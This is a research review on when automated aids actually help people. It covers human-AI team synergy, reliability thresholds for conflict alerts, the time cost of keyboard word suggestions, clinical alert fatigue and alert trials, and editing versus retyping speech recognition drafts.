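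Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine a person's answer with an AI's according to how confident each is. They derive a limit on the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, above which no such rule can beat the better of the two working alone. They tested this prediction on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had classified the same images. Pairs below the limit were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

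Their formula for the limit is exact only when both parties are close to guessing, so the direction of the result is more useful than the number. The test also requires synergy, which is a stricter standard than a positive net effect. A rule combined the answers, so the comparison leaves out the time people spend reading advice and the mistakes they make in weighing it. Still, the result is a reason to choose an assistant that makes mistakes on different cases than its users do, even if another is slightly more reliable.

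### Using 70% as a standard

When Rein and colleagues tried to apply their own estimate to Conflict Probe, the answer depended on how they counted. Their simulations, based on recorded traffic around Washington, contained about 17,000 encounters, defined as pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically. With the best settings, the software was right on 96.4% of these encounters, far above 65%.

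Most of those correct results were silences about aircraft that no controller would have worried about. When Rein and colleagues left out correct silences and divided the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, the best figure was 19.2%. The same software passed the threshold easily or fell far below it, depending on whether correct silences were counted. Neither figure was clearly the right one to compare with the threshold, because the experiments behind the threshold had also counted correct silences inconsistently. Some reported none, and in others they made up as much as 95% of all cases.

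Positive predictive value avoids this problem because it counts only alerts. The new settings raised it from about 10% to 20%, which cut false alarms from roughly nine to four for each true alert. Controllers would notice that improvement. But Rein and colleagues had found no consistent relation between positive predictive value and benefit, so they could not say whether four was few enough for the alerts to help.

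They also doubted that the estimate applied to controllers. Most of the experiments used non-experts, who have more to gain from an aid. Experienced controllers are already good at spotting conflicts, and Rein and colleagues thought that even an 80% or 90% reliable aid might make them perform worse. In the one study in their table that tested certified controllers, a 67% reliable aid made almost no difference and a 75% reliable aid helped. Rein and colleagues concluded that the FAA needed realistic simulations with varying levels of reliability to settle the question.

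The figure is even less suitable for assistants that write text or code. If half the cases are real, a yes-or-no aid can be right half the time by guessing, so a reliability of 60% is only slightly better than chance. An AI model cannot produce an acceptable legal brief by guessing, so a much lower success rate can still be useful. In the GDPval estimates, the crossover point was a win rate of about 28%.

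For a yes-or-no aid that busy people will use on a fairly even mixture of cases, 70% reliability is a reasonable warning level. Below that level, the developer should have to show in a trial that users do better with the aid than without it. A trial is still necessary above 70%, because in one of the two studies that found losses, people who used the most reliable aid (80%) did slightly worse on both measures than people with no aid, though the differences were small enough to be chance.

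## The cost of reading word suggestions on a keyboard

An alarm that catches one engine fault can be worth a lot of wasted attention, but a word suggestion on a keyboard saves a few keystrokes at most. People therefore gain from suggestions only if they take very little time to use. A typist has to notice that the suggestions have changed, look at them, read up to three words and compare them with the word she has in mind. Then she either picks one or goes back to typing. She does most of this even when the word she wants isn't there.

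A count of saved keystrokes leaves out the work of checking and picking suggestions. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) allows about 0.2 seconds for an eye movement to the list and 0.76 seconds for picking a word, and notes that a pick can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. In *How We Type with Word Suggestions* (Li and Feit, 2025), an eye-tracking study of people typing on their own phones, 68% of checks ended without a pick.

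At that rate, a typist makes about two failed checks for every successful one. If a failed check takes 0.4 seconds, for the eye movement there and back, each accepted word takes about 1.6 seconds in total. A person typing 30 words a minute on a phone presses a key every 0.4 seconds, so the suggestion must save her more than four keystrokes before she gains any time. At 76 words a minute on a desktop keyboard, it would have to save more than ten, and most English words are shorter than that. (These figures are too high for people who keep typing while they look.)

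Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, tested this trade-off by having people copy text on a phone keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when a suggestion's estimated probability passed a threshold. Showing suggestions more readily reduced the number of keyboard actions, and people preferred it, but on average it made them slower. Kristensson (2021), in *Do you use predictive text?*, points out that the experiment had only 17 participants, all using the same type of device.

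### Accurate suggestions and fast typists

In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) varied both the quality of the suggestions and how fast people could type without them. Thirty-six people copied short phrases on a computer, on a tablet lying on a table and on a phone held in one hand. They first typed ten phrases without suggestions, which provided a baseline for each person.

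The researchers knew what each person was about to type, so they could control when the right word appeared. They defined accuracy as the share of characters a person would avoid typing if they accepted every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. For example, "calm" and the space after it make five characters, so suggesting the word after "ca" saves three. Each participant was given one accuracy level, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with 12 people at each level. Accuracy in this sense differs from reliability, because a keyboard that always suggests the right word, but only once the person is halfway through typing it, scores about 0.5.

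| | Computer | Tablet | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided speed (words per minute) | 76.5 | 35.0 | 29.9 |
| Speed with suggestions, all accuracy levels | 68.2 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| Keystrokes saved, all accuracy levels | 5% | 22% | 26% |
| Keystrokes saved at 0.9 accuracy | 15% | 55% | 62% |

Averaged over the three devices, people typed about 47 words a minute unaided. With suggestions, they typed 38 when the suggestions had an accuracy of 0.1, about 43 at 0.5 and 50 at 0.9. The people with the most accurate suggestions skipped 44% of their keystrokes but typed only about 7% faster than the unaided average.

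Most people typed more slowly with suggestions than without them. The exceptions were slow typists with very accurate suggestions. On the computer, even the most accurate suggestions did not make people faster, as we would expect from the break-even formula for workers who are already quick.

Computer users picked only about one suggested word in every three phrases, yet they typed 11% more slowly than in the unaided test. Part of this loss came from the fastest typist in the study, who had the least accurate suggestions and slowed down by 79 words a minute. Without that person, the average loss on the computer would have been about 6 words a minute instead of 8. The unaided test always came first, so tiredness may have increased the measured loss, and practice may have reduced it.

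Roy and colleagues calculated that Apple's software would score 0.69 on the same phrases if it showed three suggestions, which puts it between the two higher accuracy levels, 0.5 and 0.9. A straight line between the results at those levels crosses the unaided average at about 0.7. This does not support a general 70% threshold, because accuracy means something different here and the average combines phone typists, who gained, with computer typists, who did not.

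### Large samples and autocorrect

In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) analysed typing by 37,370 volunteers who copied 15 sentences on their own phones. People who used only word prediction averaged 33 words a minute, compared with 35 for people who used no aid and 43 for people who used only autocorrect, which automatically changes misspelt words.

These differences are correlations. The volunteers chose their own settings, and slow typists have more reason to use predictions, so the predictions may not have slowed them down. Palin and colleagues also looked at a subsample of 1,475 people chosen to resemble the US population. In that group, neither the prediction users nor the autocorrect users differed significantly from people who typed without aids.

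In *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) controlled for natural typing speed in data from 15,162 phone users. They found that slower typists use suggestions more often, and that doing so slows them down further. This is better evidence of harm than the raw averages, though people may still use suggestions for long or unfamiliar words that they would have typed slowly anyway.

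Using word suggestions can slow people down even when the list usually contains the right word. *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) reports on 150 people who copied phrases on their own Android phones. The suggestion list contained the intended word 94% of the time, but people typed more slowly in phrases where they picked a suggestion than in phrases where they didn't. On average, they paused for almost a second between their last keystroke and the pick.

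Alharbi and colleagues also report that a word picked from the suggestions took about two seconds longer than the average word. That figure is less trustworthy because the picked words were longer than average, and because the reported average of five seconds per word does not fit a typing speed of 33 words a minute, at which a typical word takes less than two seconds.

Autocorrect avoids much of the reading, because the typist doesn't have to look at a list. Its main drawback is that it sometimes changes a word wrongly. In the same experiment, 93% of automatic corrections were right, and a wrong one took 5.5 seconds to fix. If people fixed every wrong correction, a right one would need to save only about 0.4 seconds to make up for the time spent on repairs. But people left 36% of the wrong corrections in the text, either because they didn't notice them or didn't care to fix them.

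Autocorrect had no significant effect on speed in this experiment. It changed only about one word in every four phrases, so even if each correction saved a worthwhile amount of time, typing speed would have changed little. This suggests autocorrect users in the bigger sample were much faster at least partly because they differ from other typists. Still, typists may adapt to good autocorrect over time. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Banovic and colleagues in which people with more accurate autocorrect typed faster, making more mistakes as they went.

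### When every keystroke is slow

Engineers first developed word prediction for people with disabilities that make typing or speaking difficult. In a 1996 study summarised by Roy and colleagues, Koester and Levine found that suggestions slowed down people with spinal cord injuries, even when they typed with a stick held in the mouth. Very slow typists should gain most from skipping keystrokes, but Koester and Levine concluded that the mental work of using the suggestions outweighed the keystrokes saved.

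Prediction software has improved since then. Trnka and colleagues, whose work Roy and colleagues also describe, compared a basic prediction method with a more advanced one on an on-screen keyboard. They found that the advanced method significantly improved typing speed. People used 93.6% of the available keystroke savings with the advanced method but only 78.2% with the basic one. Better predictions therefore offered more savings and led people to use a larger share of them. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, people likewise used about half of the available savings at an accuracy of 0.9 but only 15% at the two lower accuracy levels.

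These results are consistent if the benefit of word suggestions depends on both the typist and the quality of the predictions. A slow typist gains more from each saved keystroke, but reading poor predictions can still take more attention than the saved keystrokes are worth. A slow typist may also take longer to read the list, which would reduce that gain.

### Knowing when to look

A typist can lose less time to word suggestions by checking the list only when it is likely to help. Kristensson and a colleague simulated different rules for when to look, assuming that a keystroke takes 0.26 seconds and that looking at a suggestion and selecting it takes 0.45 seconds. The best rule was to ignore suggestions for words of fewer than six letters and to type three letters before checking. It raised speed by only two words a minute, while the worst rules lowered it by as much as eight. The gain could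 be smaller in practice, since Li and Feit allow 0.76 seconds just for selecting a suggestion, not counting the time spent looking at it.

Li and Feit's WSTypist simulates a typist who learns a strategy by trial and error. At each step, the simulated typist chooses whether to look at the keyboard, the text or the suggestion list, and whether to type a letter, delete one, pick a suggestion or wait. After each word, it receives a score that rises with correct spelling and falls with the time taken. Li and Feit added a bonus for picking a suggestion, whether or not the pick saved time, because real people use suggestions that don't make them faster.

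Li and Feit then varied how often the right word appeared before the simulated typists had finished typing it. When suggestions were better, the typists used the list more, but they also checked it without success more often. The balance was best when the right word appeared 60–70% of the time, and Li and Feit describe the behaviour above that range as overreliance. They estimate that the figure for commercial keyboards is between 45% and 80%.

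This finding needs a test with real typists. The simulation's built-in bonus for picking suggestions may itself encourage unnecessary checks, and in the experiment by Roy and colleagues, people typed fastest with the most accurate suggestions. The two studies measure accuracy differently, so their results do not directly conflict. In the simulation, typing also improved without better predictions when the keyboard gave priority to longer words, which save more keystrokes, and when it put the top suggestion in the text itself, where the typist could accept it with a shortcut.

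### Suggesting whole phrases

Language models can suggest several words at once, which can save more typing but gives the writer more to read. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021), Buschek, Zürn and Eiband asked 156 people to write four short emails each on a computer. Participants wrote one email with no suggestions and the others with one, three or six suggestions at a time. Each suggestion was up to four words long.

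| Suggestions shown at a time | Time per email | Time to choose an accepted phrase | Share of lists that led to an accepted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 s | – | – |
| One | 188 s | 2.4 s | 10% |
| Three | 209 s | 4.0 s | 15% |
| Six | 247 s | 5.5 s | 19% |

People took significantly longer per email with six suggestions than with none or one. The other differences in time could be due to chance. Four words take about three seconds to type at the computer typing speed Roy and colleagues measured, less time than people needed to choose from a list of three phrases. People also edited about a fifth of the phrases they accepted.

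The phrases came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones. A better model would offer more phrases worth accepting, and people would probably edit fewer of them. But they would still have to read each phrase and decide whether it matched what they meant. A fluent phrase with a slightly different meaning may take longer to judge than an obviously bad one.

Suggestions can also increase speed. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, found that people entered text faster with suggestions when captioning images, although the benefit was smaller for faster typists. The captions were also shorter and contained fewer words that the software did not predict. Whether these writers were better off depends on whether the missing words mattered. A caption that leaves out an unusual detail may be quicker to write but less useful to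 a reader, and measuring typing speed would not show that loss.

### Why people choose help that slows them down

People may have good reasons to prefer typing with suggestions even when it is slower. Someone with sore hands may accept a little more typing time to press far fewer keys. An uncertain speller can check a word in the list, which may save her from looking it up or misspelling it. Lehmann and colleagues identified eight ways in which people use suggestions, including completing words, correcting them and choosing the next word. Some people leave out capitals and apostrophes on purpose and use a suggestion to add them.

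Suggestions can also supply ideas. In the email experiment, 22% of participants said the suggestions gave them inspiration, while 15% mentioned efficiency. Others valued help with wording or getting unstuck. People writing in a second language accepted suggestions more often than native speakers did. They averaged 215 seconds per email with one suggestion at a time, versus 234 with none. That difference could be due to chance, but these writers have more to gain from suggestions because finding the right phrase in a second language can take much longer than typing it.

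The evidence that suggestions make typing feel easier is less consistent. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, people with the most accurate suggestions were more satisfied and found the suggestions less distracting than people with worse ones, but they did not report significantly less effort or mental demand. The researchers did not collect comparable ratings for unaided typing, so the suggestions may still have made the task easier than typing without them. Autocorrect can make typing feel harder when it fails. Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) found that it affects frustration and how mentally and physically demanding people find typing.

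Some people may also like suggestions because they wrongly believe that suggestions save time. The participants who predicted that a chatbot would save them nearly a minute per task made a similar mistake. A keyboard developer could test this by measuring how fast people type with and without suggestions, showing them both speeds and letting them choose. Those who keep suggestions on are probably willing to type more slowly, while those who turn them off had misjudged how much suggestions slowed them down.

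## Interruptions and ignored warnings from clinical alerts

Hospital software often gives its advice in a pop-up window that a doctor has to read or dismiss before going back to the patient's record. These alerts can do harm in two ways. Even a correct alert interrupts other work, and people who see many false or unimportant alerts become less likely to act on the ones that matter.

### The cost of an interruption

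An interruption of a few seconds is enough to make people lose their place in a task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) asked 300 students to repeat a cycle of seven short steps, each a simple choice such as whether a character was red or yellow. The steps' initials spelled UNRAVEL, so students knew the order and only had to remember which step came next. Every six steps on average, they had to stop and type two or four characters.

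After interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% once they were back in the sequence. After interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. That is about one extra mistake for every 25 longer interruptions and every 43 shorter ones.

The students made the choices within each step as accurately as before, so they had lost their place but not their general concentration. The first step after a longer interruption took only 0.3 seconds more than usual, and the shorter interruptions caused no measurable delay. An experiment that measured only speed would have missed most of the harm. Altmann and colleagues point out that earlier experiments usually found slower work but no more errors, perhaps because people could use the screen to work out where they had been.

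Office workers can be away from a task for much longer. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged two weeks of computer use by 27 Microsoft employees, who received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. After 41% of the email alerts, the employees switched to their email within 15 seconds. After switching, they took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. When the switch was immediate, they needed another 16 and a half minutes to fully resume what they had been doing.

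People spent some of the 26 minutes answering messages and working on other things, so not all of that time was wasted. They also took about as long to resume when they switched to email several minutes after an alert, which suggests that much of the delay comes from checking email, whatever prompts it. The study had no comparison period without alerts, so it cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of checking email. A doctor who dismisses a pop-up stays in the same program, so her loss is probably closer to that of the students, who sometimes skipped or repeated a step.

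### Slow responses to true alarms

An alert's mistakes also change how people respond to it. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, attending to other things while it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which is the cry-wolf effect seen in the gauge experiment. Misses mainly reduce reliance, because people who expect misses keep checking for themselves.

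Wickens and colleagues measured the cry-wolf effect in their simulated drone flights. The 39 student pilots flew a route, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. Some failures occurred while a pilot was inspecting a target.

| Alert for system failures | Failures caught when busy | Response time when busy | Response time when not busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 7.2 s |
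| Always right | 100% | 4.8 s | 2.2 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 3.4 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 3.0 s |

When pilots were not busy, every group caught every failure, and pilots with any of the three alerts responded faster than pilots with none. When they were busy, pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms caught fewer than half as many failures as pilots with no alert. Eye tracking showed that they were slow to respond because they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots whose alert was always right. After looking, the slower group took about seven more seconds to respond. The percentages are imprecise because each group had only around ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot, but the differences between groups are large.

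Wickens and Colcombe viewed false alarms more favourably, because pilots in their cockpit experiments did better with the alert that made more false alarms and fewer misses. With that alert, pilots' sensitivity (*d′*) in judging collision courses was 3.38, compared with 1.89 with the other, and their steering errors were about 11% smaller. There was still some cry-wolf effect, since pilots using that alert responded up to a second more slowly to possible collisions when the steering was easy.

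Wickens and Colcombe suggest that the delay may have helped, because the aircraft's paths became clearer while pilots waited. Fewer misses also meant that pilots could safely spend less time watching the traffic display. Neither explanation fully accounts for such a large gain in accuracy. A different group of 12 pilots used each alert, so the groups may have differed in skill. No group worked without an alert, so the experiments don't show that either alert was better than none.

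About 70% of the alerts in the more favourable cockpit experiment were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result where fewer than half are. But most alerts in the drone experiment were also true, so a high share of true alerts does not by itself prevent the cry-wolf effect from doing harm. The time available probably matters too. Drone pilots had 30 seconds to catch a failure while searching for camouflaged targets, and double-checking an alert took most of that time.

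### Why clinicians override alerts

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports that prescribers override most warnings about drug interactions. A separate review of 34 studies from Asia, Europe and the United States found override rates between 55% and 98%. Overriding a warning means going ahead with the order despite it, which can be the right decision if the prescriber already knows about the interaction and has planned for it. A high override rate therefore shows that many alerts do not change the order, but not how many of them prescribers should have followed.

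Hospitals often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing many false or unimportant ones. Ray and Wilson (2026) note that researchers lack clear criteria for identifying it. The term covers at least two explanations. Clinicians may have too many alerts to sort through at once, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so more exposure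 could hardly have lowered that rate.

More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-point increase in the percentage of repeats, and 30% less likely for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients they saw made no difference, which suggests that the alerts were a bigger problem than workload.

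If each extra reminder lowers acceptance by 30%, clinicians accept the most reminders in total when they get about three per visit. A fourth would reduce the total, because lower acceptance of the first three would outweigh the chance that clinicians accept the fourth. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, which an observational study cannot establish. Clinicians who receive more reminders may differ from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

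Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped noticing alerts, as acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over the following months. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, their own results suggest that a hospital would gain more from removing repeated reminders than from redesigning old ones to look new.

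Other alerts are false most of the time. Hundreds of American hospitals received a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with their records software from Epic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert setting they examined, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of its alerts were correct, so there were about seven false alarms for every correct alert.

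A true alert is useful only if clinicians have not already acted on the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one such patient for every 38 alerts. The test used past records and did not measure how alerts affected patients, but a doctor who received these alerts would have had good reason to respond slowly to the next one.

Similar complaints come from wards where patients wear sensors that monitor their vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four, though these counts are a poor measure of the size of the harm. In some hospitals, staff deliberately turned alarms off or avoided them. Turning off an alarm also removes any benefit from its true alerts.

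### A blocking alert that delayed treatment

A hospital can force clinicians to respond to an alert by blocking the order. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital whose software used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used different levels for different kinds of problem, so the strength of the alert may not explain the whole difference. Blocking makes people comply even when the alert is wrong for the patient.

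Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial of a prescribing alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert blocked orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. One group received the alert and could get around the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already standard practice.

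The block made clinicians more likely to give up an order. After 57% of the 194 alerts, they gave up the order for at least ten minutes. In the comparison group, clinicians gave up 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

But four patients in the alert group did not get drugs they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. These four were about one in 13 of the 52 patients in the group who had triggered an alert. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to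 deny the alert to the comparison group.

The trial does not establish whether the alert left patients worse off overall. Strom and Schinnar write that finding out how much bleeding the drug combination caused would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. The alert might have prevented enough bleeding to justify four delays. But the trial does establish that the number of changed prescriptions, which made the alert look very successful, was a poor measure of its net effect.

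### Accurate kidney alerts that did not help

False alarms cannot explain the result of a larger trial. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that told clinicians when a patient's kidney function had dropped sharply. The condition has no symptoms, and clinicians often miss it. The software detected it from blood tests, and only 11 of the 6,030 patients in the trial turned out never to have had it, because of laboratory errors.

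The trial took place in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to an alert that appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. The researchers counted how many patients died, needed dialysis or had a worsening kidney injury within 14 days. They had decided in advance that the alert had to reduce this number by about a fifth to justify interrupting clinicians.

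The alert did not reduce the rate of poor outcomes, which was 21.3% with the alert and 20.9% without. Clinicians had noticed the alert, since they ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests and recorded the condition more often. The same clinicians often treated patients from both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to everyone, which would have hidden some of the benefit. However, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the result changed as the trial went on.

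The deaths differed sharply between types of hospital:

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the usual-care group. Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation, because a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start lowered the increase in risk from 82% to 58%. The death rate in the usual-care group was 8.6%, the same as among similar patients at those hospitals before the trial, so an unusually low rate in that group does not explain the difference.

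There are also reasons to doubt the finding. The researchers had planned to look at each hospital separately, but chose to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. When researchers can divide hospitals in many ways, some divisions will show large differences by chance. If alerts really raised deaths at two hospitals, the result for all six implies that alerts may have lowered deaths at the other four, where the difference was not significant. Wilson and colleagues call these analyses "hypothesis generating" and say it is premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

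The researchers also could not determine how the alert would have caused deaths. Extra fluids did not explain them. The number of other alerts that clinicians received did not either, which is evidence against alert fatigue as the cause. Other possible explanations include that the alert distracted clinicians from more urgent care or made them feel obliged to act when no treatment was needed. Larger hospitals may have had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes.

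The researchers did not ask patients for consent, partly because everyone involved assumed that an alert posed minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues now consider that assumption wrong. Even without the finding on deaths, the trial is strong evidence that an accurate alert can take up clinicians' attention without measurably benefiting patients.

### What the more helpful alerts have in common

According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024), seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts had reported benefits for patients, while randomised trials had found less benefit and possible harm. Wilson and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital system introduced decision support for kidney injury. Other improvements in care could have contributed to the fall.

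*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies of both kinds, covering 41,837 patients. Alerts made no significant difference to deaths. Kidney injury got worse in about 173 of every 1,000 patients with alerts, compared with 190 without. But more patients with alerts received dialysis, 68 per 1,000 compared with 59. Alerts may have led to unnecessary treatment or helped clinicians recognise more patients who needed it. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of the dialysis result as very low.

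Alerts helped more when they came with recommendations for care. In those studies, patients with alerts were 15% less likely to get worse, and the difference from studies of alerts alone was statistically significant. Wilson's 2021 alert included a link to a set of standard tests but no advice specific to the patient, such as which drug to stop. In a British trial that combined alerts with a package of care measures, patients left hospital sooner, though deaths did not change.

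Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues tested more specific advice in a later trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which studied patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that might worsen it. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reported that clinicians who received the alerts stopped more of these drugs, and that one subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients had better outcomes. The increase in stopped drugs is a firmer result than the subgroup benefit, which calls for the same caution as the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals.

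An alert is therefore more likely to help if the person who sees it can do something useful in response. This also explains why accuracy was not enough in the 2021 trial. Doctors have no proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general, so telling them about it more often could not do much good. Stopping a harmful drug, however, is a specific step they can take at once.

Timing probably matters too, though the evidence comes mostly from what clinicians say. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, hospital staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason. The 2021 kidney alert appeared at that same moment. A warning about a drug would be easier to use while the doctor is prescribing it. Iqbal and Horvitz cite research showing that people take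 longer to return to a task if they are interrupted during demanding work.

Whether an alert is useful or a nuisance can depend on who receives it. The 2021 kidney alert went to everyone who could write orders for the patient, typically seven people, and each had to deal with it separately. It did not go to pharmacists or nurses, who Wilson and colleagues think might have made better use of it. In the New York study, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug warnings, but they accepted fewer than 1% of them. Sending such warnings to different people would do little good unless the hospital also removed the unnecessary ones.

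## Correcting a speech recognition draft or starting afresh

A clinician can dismiss an unwanted alert and carry on, but someone who gets a faulty transcript still has to produce a correct one, either by editing the draft or by typing the whole text. Typing involves listening and writing down what is said, while editing involves listening while reading the draft, noticing where the two differ, moving the cursor there and making the change. The person editing has to check every word equally carefully, because she doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong.

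Some errors are also hard to notice. Speech recognisers match words to sounds, so a wrong word often sounds like the right one. An editor who has just read the wrong word may believe she hears it in the recording. A plausible draft can therefore lead her to make mistakes she would not have made transcribing from scratch.

The usual measure of a draft is its word error rate, the number of words substituted, inserted or dropped divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "How was your trip to Florida?" and the recogniser writes "train" instead of "trip", one of the six words is wrong and the error rate is about 17%. The measure gives every error the same weight, although a wrong drug name matters more than a missing "the".

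### The 30% threshold

Gaur (2015), in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, looked for the point at which editing a draft stops saving time. The experiment used 16 one-minute TED talk clips and 160 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group of 16 workers typed the clips from scratch, and nine other groups of 16 edited drafts with word error rates between 15% and 55%. Gaur accepted only transcripts with a word error rate below 10%, so nobody could save time by submitting a bad draft unchanged.

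The errors in the drafts were realistic because Gaur made the recogniser search less thoroughly for the best match, rather than changing words at random. The recogniser therefore made more of its usual kinds of mistake.

Gaur reports that editing a draft was faster than typing from scratch only when the draft's word error rate was under 30%. Above that, workers took longer as the drafts got worse, until the rate reached about 45%, when times began to fall because more workers gave up on the draft. When more than half the words were wrong, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the text and started over, compared with 7.1% when the rate was under 30%.

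The mediocre drafts were therefore the most harmful. Workers would have been better off ignoring a draft with a 40% error rate, but most tried to correct it. In a longer paper with the same title, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) describe how workers tended to correct words in place at first, then type new words without removing the old ones, and finally delete what remained of the draft. Workers who did this spent time editing and still typed much of the text themselves.

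The longer paper also includes an experiment in which 16 workers each edited drafts of varying quality, and the results support the same threshold. Workers who had seen good drafts were less willing to abandon poor ones. A recogniser that usually works well may therefore waste more of its users' effort when it fails, because they have learned that editing is worthwhile.

A word error rate of 30%, which means that roughly 70% of the words are right, resembles the 70% threshold for warning systems only by coincidence. In the experiments on warnings, each case counted as a whole as either right or wrong. A draft with a 30% error rate has about six errors in every 20 words, so hardly any of its longer sentences are entirely right, but it can still save time because the editor keeps the correct words in each sentence.

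### An experiment in which editing was twice as fast

*Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, by Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, also used TED talks, but its results were much more favourable to editing. The nine participants were skilled German transcribers, German computer science students and Filipino crowd workers. They transcribed passages of up to 15 words that the recogniser had marked as doubtful.

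Participants switched between four methods: typing into an empty box, editing the draft, editing it while a second copy showed the doubtful words in red, and retyping every word in an empty box below the coloured draft. The table gives the error rate of the finished text and the time spent per word, excluding typing. Both are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and passages.

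| Method | Word error rate afterwards | Time per word, apart from typing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft left as it was | 17.6% | – |
| Typing into an empty box | 21.2% | 0.9 s |
| Retyping with the draft in view | 14.4% | 0.6 s |
| Editing the draft | 13.1% | 1.8 s |
| Editing with doubtful words in red | 13.4% | 1.9 s |

Editing a speech recognition draft was about twice as fast overall as typing a transcript from scratch. Checking and moving around the draft took about twice as long per word as listening and remembering did when people typed from scratch, but editors typed far fewer words, and each typed word took another 3.9 seconds. If 30% of the words need typing, editing takes about 3.0 seconds per word, compared with 4.8 for typing everything. Sperber and colleagues estimate that editing loses its advantage only when people have to type more than 67% of the words.

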